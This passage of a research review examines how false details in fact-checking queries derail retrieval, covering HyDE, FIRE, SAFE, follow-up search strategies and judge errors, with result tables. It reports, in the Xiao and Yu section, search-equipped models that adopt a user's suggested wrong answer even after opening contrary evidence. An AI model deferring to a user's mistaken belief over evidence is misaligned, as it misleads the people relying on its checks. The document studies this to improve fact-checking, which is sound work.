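Opposite passages can find the same evidence because they share words with it. One example is the claim that Sean Connery refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cites a biography of Jobs, and the refuting one states that Connery never turned down such an offer. Both contain "Connery" and "Apple", as does a document that disproves the claim by tracing the letter to a satirical website. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) summarise that document in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*. Their checker, HerO 2, still searches with hypothetical fact-checking articles,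 and it came second in that year's AVeriTeC competition.

The stable shares may hide changes in individual verdicts, because a claim that moves from refuted to supported cancels out one that moves the other way. Bakke and Heggelund give the example of a false claim about the politician Matt Gaetz that received three different verdicts across the four versions. Some of these changes may be due to chance. When *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* sent a judge the same 293 requests twice, 20 verdicts changed, but the number of correct verdicts on each dataset changed by only one.

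The model also refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied only that it couldn't assist, which is useless as a query. It refused 5.3% of the supporting passages and 0.1% of the others, so the experiment probably understates the effect of a fully one-sided search.

### Why some false queries work and others fail

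None of these experiments varied the amount of false material in a single text while keeping the rest the same. The explanation below is therefore an inference from comparing different studies, although a few of them tested parts of it.

The length of the query probably matters most. "Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Peking, China?" has five important words, and two of them are false. A hypothetical document has dozens of words, so one wrong name is mixed with many details about the right subject. Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the words that such methods add to a query. HyDE added 87 on average, and about 57 of them appeared in no relevant document. A filter that left fewer than five of these unsupported words gave almost the same NDCG@10 (0.403) as HyDE (0.399).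 The extra words did little harm on average, though many were presumably irrelevant rather than false.

Length helps only if the rest of the text stays on the right subject. A model that has placed the signing in Peking might go on to describe the Qing dynasty and its Chinese negotiators. If those words add 11 points to the Peking passage's score, that passage outranks the Westphalia passage 19 to 18, despite the correct history in the draft. Repeating the original question in the query, as SARDI does, limits this drift.

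The false detail also has to be distinctive to do much damage. Abe and colleagues found that when a model didn't know the answer to an MS MARCO question, its passages failed to improve BM25 on "what" and "who" questions but still helped on "how" questions. They explain that an answer to a "who" question usually contains a proper name, which retrievers weight heavily, while instructions for doing something rarely depend on one. Hallucinated claims tend to be the harder case because most of their disputed details are names, dates and places.

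Whether a false detail matches anything depends on what the collection contains. AVeriTeC's documents include pages from fact-checking sites, which repeat false claims to debunk them, so a slanted query can do well there. In all of Wikipedia, by contrast, "Peking" and "Christopher Nolan" each lead to many pages on other subjects. For most of its test sets, SARDI searched only the passages supplied with the questions, which leaves fewer wrong pages to find. But it also gained nearly nine points on HotpotQA, where it searched a full Wikipedia collection, so a small collection can't fully explain its results.

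The benefit of a long, partly invented query also depends on the retriever, and it shrinks as the retriever gets better at handling short, accurate queries. Jaiswal and colleagues tested SPLADE, a strong retriever that learns how much weight to give each word. Across their six collections, its average NDCG@10 was about 0.60 with the question alone and 0.54 with HyDE. Filtering out most of the unsupported words raised the HyDE score only to 0.56.

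Dong and colleagues created short false claims by swapping one name for another, and these claims combine several conditions that make the refuting evidence hard to retrieve. Each claim has few true details and a distinctive false name, and is searched against a large encyclopedia with many pages that could match it. Researchers could test the effect of added context directly by putting the same false names into increasingly long passages about the right subject and recording the length at which the refuting passage returns to the top results.

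## Follow-up searches, and whether better search gives better verdicts

A checker can search more than once. If the query "Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Peking, China?" returns passages about a treaty of 1887, a language model may detect that they are about the wrong treaty and search again with "Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed?" The second query leaves out the false detail, so the checker can recover from the failed search without having to guess beforehand which detail was false.

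Follow-up searching can also repeat the error. The model may take a passage about the Treaty of Peking as confirmation and stop. Or it may write its next query from the claim, which is still in its prompt, and search for "Peace of Westphalia Peking 1648", which would return much the same passages. Suppose each of three searches has a 50% chance of missing the refuting passage. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If all three queries contain the same false detail, the searches tend to miss it together, and that chance could stay close to 50%.

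### SAFE and FIRE

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits a long answer into individual facts and checks each one with Google. According to *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a fixed number of queries for each fact, one after another, and then judges whether the results together support it. An easy fact therefore takes as many searches as a hard one.

Their own system, FIRE, lets the model decide after each step whether it needs to search:

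1. The model reads the claim and the evidence so far, which at first is none. If it is confident, it gives a verdict of true or false. Otherwise it writes a search query.
2. FIRE sends the query to Google, adds the results to the evidence and returns to the first step.
3. Once the number of searches reaches a set limit, the model has to give a verdict.

In early tests, the models kept writing almost identical queries, even when told to look for new information. Xie and colleagues therefore made FIRE stop searching when successive queries or results were too similar. On 631 claims, this cut the cost of searching from $0.44 to $0.29 and hardly changed accuracy. Prompting for more varied queries didn't help. Stopping early doesn't replace a bad query with a better one, and none of FIRE's three steps keeps a false detail out of the query.

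The table compares FIRE with three other checkers, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 559 claims from three datasets. The F1 scores are for identifying false claims.

| Checker | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Model cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | $1.49 | $3.67 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 | $1.28 | not given |
| SAFE | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 | $0.43 | $2.93 |
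| FIRE | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 | $0.14 | $0.20 |
| FIRE without search | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 | $0.11 | – |

FIRE was the best of these on only one dataset, but it was much cheaper. Its model costs were 7.6 times lower than the other three checkers' average, and its search costs were 16.5 times lower than the average of the two whose search costs are known. At the quoted price of about a tenth of a cent per search, FIRE's search costs work out to roughly 190 searches for the 559 claims, and SAFE's to about 2,800, or five per claim.

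Most of the saving therefore comes from not searching at all. With the larger GPT-4o, searching raised F1 on FacTool-QA from 0.57 to 0.68 but slightly lowered scores on the other two datasets. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to search made it stricter but not more accurate. Requiring at least one search raised the share of false claims it caught from 74% to 78%, but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 84% to 81%. With at least two searches, the figures were 77% and 79%.

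Xie and colleagues also examined 135 wrong verdicts by hand. They attributed 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence from outside the model and 16 to false information in the model's memory. Another 44 came from problems in the test data, such as unclear claims and wrong labels.

A more recent paper, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. After reading three passages, the judge could either give a verdict or ask for a second search, which returned eight passages. The test used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

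| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| One search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Second search if requested | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

Allowing a second search added six correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and lost two on ClimateCheck. Some of the gain may come from reading eight passages instead of three. The judge did best without any search, except when it had the annotators' evidence. Fact-checkers had published verdicts on most of the AVeriTeC claims years earlier, so the model may have remembered them. When given poor passages, it probably answered "not enough evidence" instead. A newly hallucinated claim has no published verdict to remember, so the 81% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on one.

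### Searching with a wrong answer in the prompt

When a checker writes a follow-up query, the claim is usually in its prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a suggested wrong answer affects a search. They built 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In each collection, three records from the time of the events support the right answer, and three later records support a wrong one. For example, when the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, the right answer is Dagny Vantiel and the wrong one is Maren Corvane.

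The models could make up to eight calls, each running a keyword search or opening a document. In one condition, they received only the question. In another, the user also said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane and asked the model to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how this wrong hypothesis changed the results. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the right answer.

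| Model | Correct answers | Trials with counter-evidence in the results | Trials in which the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
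| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The small gains in the last three rows could be due to chance. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it often returned empty responses, at different rates in the two conditions.

The models failed at different points. The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next's search results usually still included it, but the model often didn't open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it nearly as often as before but gave more wrong answers. Even after opening a document that supported the right answer, MiniMax adopted the wrong one in about 45% of trials, compared with 23% when the user had suggested nothing.

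The failures of the GPT models look like the Peking search. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, up from 14%, and the share of its searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%. But Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation. Their search tool matches words, so any query containing "Maren Corvane" favours documents with that name. A model trying to disprove the hypothesis could type the same words and get the same documents. Separating the two explanations would take a search tool that ignored the name, or queries that sought confirmation without using it.

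Xiao and Yu also tried adding one of two instructions to the model's prompt. The first was to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in correct answers, in percentage points, when the user had suggested the wrong answer.

| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
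|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The first instruction recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and most of Luna's. The second probably helped them less because a model can't read both sides if its searches returned only one. GLM-5 improved by 30 points, although the share of trials in which it opened counter-evidence rose by only 1.5 points, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but did worse. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory.

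Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a similar tendency in a task that involved no documents. Models had to work out a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples, and they often proposed ones that fitted their current guess. Telling the models to consider counterexamples raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56% on average.

A run of failed searches can also make a model less likely to change direction. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten search steps down a dead end, or an equally long record of irrelevant steps. Qwen3-Next's rate of finding the productive line of search was 63.5 percentage points lower after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps. The rate was 4 to 17 points lower for seven other models, and MiniMax was unaffected.

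The order of the results also mattered. Nine models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points, when the document supporting it was listed first among the same three documents on the first page. A false detail in the query could therefore do harm by moving a misleading passage up the ranking, even when the refuting passage is still on the page.

These collections differ from the ones a checker normally searches. Each has fewer than 30 documents of about 17 words, and three of those documents support the wrong answer. A newly hallucinated claim may have no documents that support it.

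### Five ways to control a search

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tests follow-up searches on real datasets and traces the evidence from the collection to the verdict. The researchers used 293 claims from FEVER, a harder version called FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. One model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, wrote the queries and gave the verdicts. They compared five methods:

- **Single search.** The checker searches once, using the claim.
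- **Gate.** After searching with the claim, the model decides whether the passages are enough. If not, it names the missing fact and searches again, up to three rounds in all.
- **Planned questions.** The model writes up to three verification questions before searching, then one follow-up query for each question still open.
- **Chained questions.** The model plans up to four steps and puts the answer to one into the next query.
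- **Agent.** The model chooses its own searches, up to six, and picks the passages for the judge.

Each claim was checked against a small collection and a full one. For the two FEVER sets, the small collections had 46 and 52 passages, all from the annotated evidence, and the full one had 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. For AVeriTeC, the small collections held the annotators' questions and answers for each claim, and the full ones held archived web pages. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with the small collection first.

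| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Planned questions | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Chained questions | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
| Agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

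In the small collections, a single search with the claim gave the judge all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so follow-up searches had almost nothing left to find. This doesn't show that false details are harmless, because almost any query would find the evidence among some 50 passages. Chained questions did much worse, partly because the small model often failed at an intermediate step and the researchers counted those cases as wrong.

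No other method recovered the accuracy that the single search lost in the full collections. Searching Wikipedia with the claim itself still worked fairly well and gave the judge complete evidence for 109 of 128 claims. Planned questions completed the evidence for 5 of the other 19 claims, but missed some of it for 2 claims where the single search had succeeded.

The agent's gains on FEVER and AVeriTeC may be chance. When the researchers reran the single search, its accuracy was 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%, a change of two to five points on each dataset. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was right on 54.2% and the single search on 55.7%. In a later run with less random variation between identical requests, the gate gained one to four points, far less than the loss from using the full collections.

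AVeriTeC shows most clearly which claims suffered. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for each label.

| Correct label | Claims | Single search, small collections | Single search, full collections | Agent, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 66 | 42 | 20 | 23 |
| Supported | 21 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

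False details in the queries could explain part of the larger loss on refuted claims. But the agent, which could write its own queries, got only three more refuted claims right than the single search did. Either the agent kept the false details in its queries, or something else caused most of the loss.

The evidence also changed, from short answers written by annotators to pages of text. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited pages had all of those pages in their collection. Missing pages can't fully explain the drop, though, because correct verdicts on those 39 claims also fell, from 26 to 13.

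### Passages selected by the original claim

The design may have hidden some of the benefit of better follow-up queries. When the gate or the planned questions lead to new passages, the checker pools them with the earlier results. A second model, called a reranker, then scores each passage against the original claim, and the judge reads only the highest-scoring ones, up to eight.

Reranking passages against the claim could bring the false detail back after a good query has left it out. The query "Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed?" might add the right article to the pool. The reranker would then compare that article with the claim that the signing took place in Peking, and passages about treaties signed in Peking could score higher. If eight passages did, the article would never reach the judge. This is an inference from the design, as the researchers didn't test other ways of selecting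 passages. They do note that a new passage can push out one selected earlier.

Some of their figures suggest that the effect is small. After a single search on Wikipedia, 111 claims had complete evidence in the pool, and only two no longer had it after selection. The reranker also processes the claim and the passage together, which may make it less sensitive to a stray name than a retriever. But a search with the claim had found every passage in that pool, so they all matched the claim fairly well. A passage that only a general query can find is more likely to be dropped during selection.

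The agent picked its own passages, so selecting passages by how well they match the claim can't explain its results. It found complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims and passed it on for 85, so it lost more evidence at this stage than the reranker did. A checker could score each passage against the query that found it instead of against the claim, or reserve some of the eight places for each query.

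### Search errors and judgement errors

Even after a perfect search, the judge must still read the evidence correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* sorts the wrong verdicts reached after a single search by where the annotated evidence was first lost. The table covers the claims that had annotated evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
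| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but not selected | 2 | 3 |
| Reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

Nearly all the errors with small collections came after the search, while most of those with full collections came before the judge had read anything. The last column is less certain, because for AVeriTeC "reached the judge" means only that the judge received some passage from every cited page, and that passage may not have been the relevant one. The judge may also have had other good evidence that the annotators didn't use.

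The most common error in the small collections was answering "not enough information" about a claim that the evidence settled. This happened 33 times with complete evidence. In 15 of these cases the judge abstained, for instance because it didn't count a claim's origin on a satirical site as a refutation. In the other 18, the judge reached a verdict and the checker's rules overturned it.

One rule required extra proof for claims that report what someone said. The word "declared" in a claim about Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case triggered this rule, which then withdrew a correct refutation. Together, the rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, and better searching would not have prevented any of that loss.

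Usmanova and colleagues attribute more of the errors to search. When they replaced retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence, the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models rose by 14 to 22 points across four datasets. That gain measures the effect of perfect evidence, which no search engine will supply. AVeriTeC's hand-written evidence is also easier to judge than an ordinary web page. Both studies found that a judge does better with the right evidence, but they differ on how many errors remain, which depends on the judge, its rules and the dataset.

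*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows how a checker can make the opposite mistake and refute true claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and judged each one against five passages retrieved from four European heart guidelines, with the claim itself as the query. The researchers tried four ways of dividing up and filtering the guidelines, ran each three times, and reviewed all 606 refutations from the first round of checking.

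| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Refutations |
|---|---|
| Hallucination that contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| Consistent with the guidelines (checker's error) | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Taken from a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Better search improved the verdicts. The best set-up, which split the guidelines into small pieces and searched only the relevant section, caught 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations, compared with 42 for the simplest one. But only 44.7% to 50.6% of the refuted claims were true hallucinations, depending on the set-up, and the rest were wrongly refuted.

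Diverted searches are unlikely to be the main cause. The collection covered only heart disease, and two thirds of the distinct hallucinations were near errors, such as a slightly wrong threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. More direct evidence comes from a second judge, GPT-5.4, which read the same passages and did not refute 122 of the 235 claims that the first judge had wrongly refuted. At least those errors could have been avoided without another search. The second judge wrongly refuted the other 113 as well.

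Wrong refutations matter more when a checker also rewrites the answer. Masimov and colleagues' system rewrote every refuted claim, which sometimes turned a true statement into a false one. The corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. Even so, the system did more good than harm, since only 1.7% of its final answers contained a genuine error that it had flagged. Based on a doctor's blind review, about 3.2% of the claims the checker accepted were wrong.
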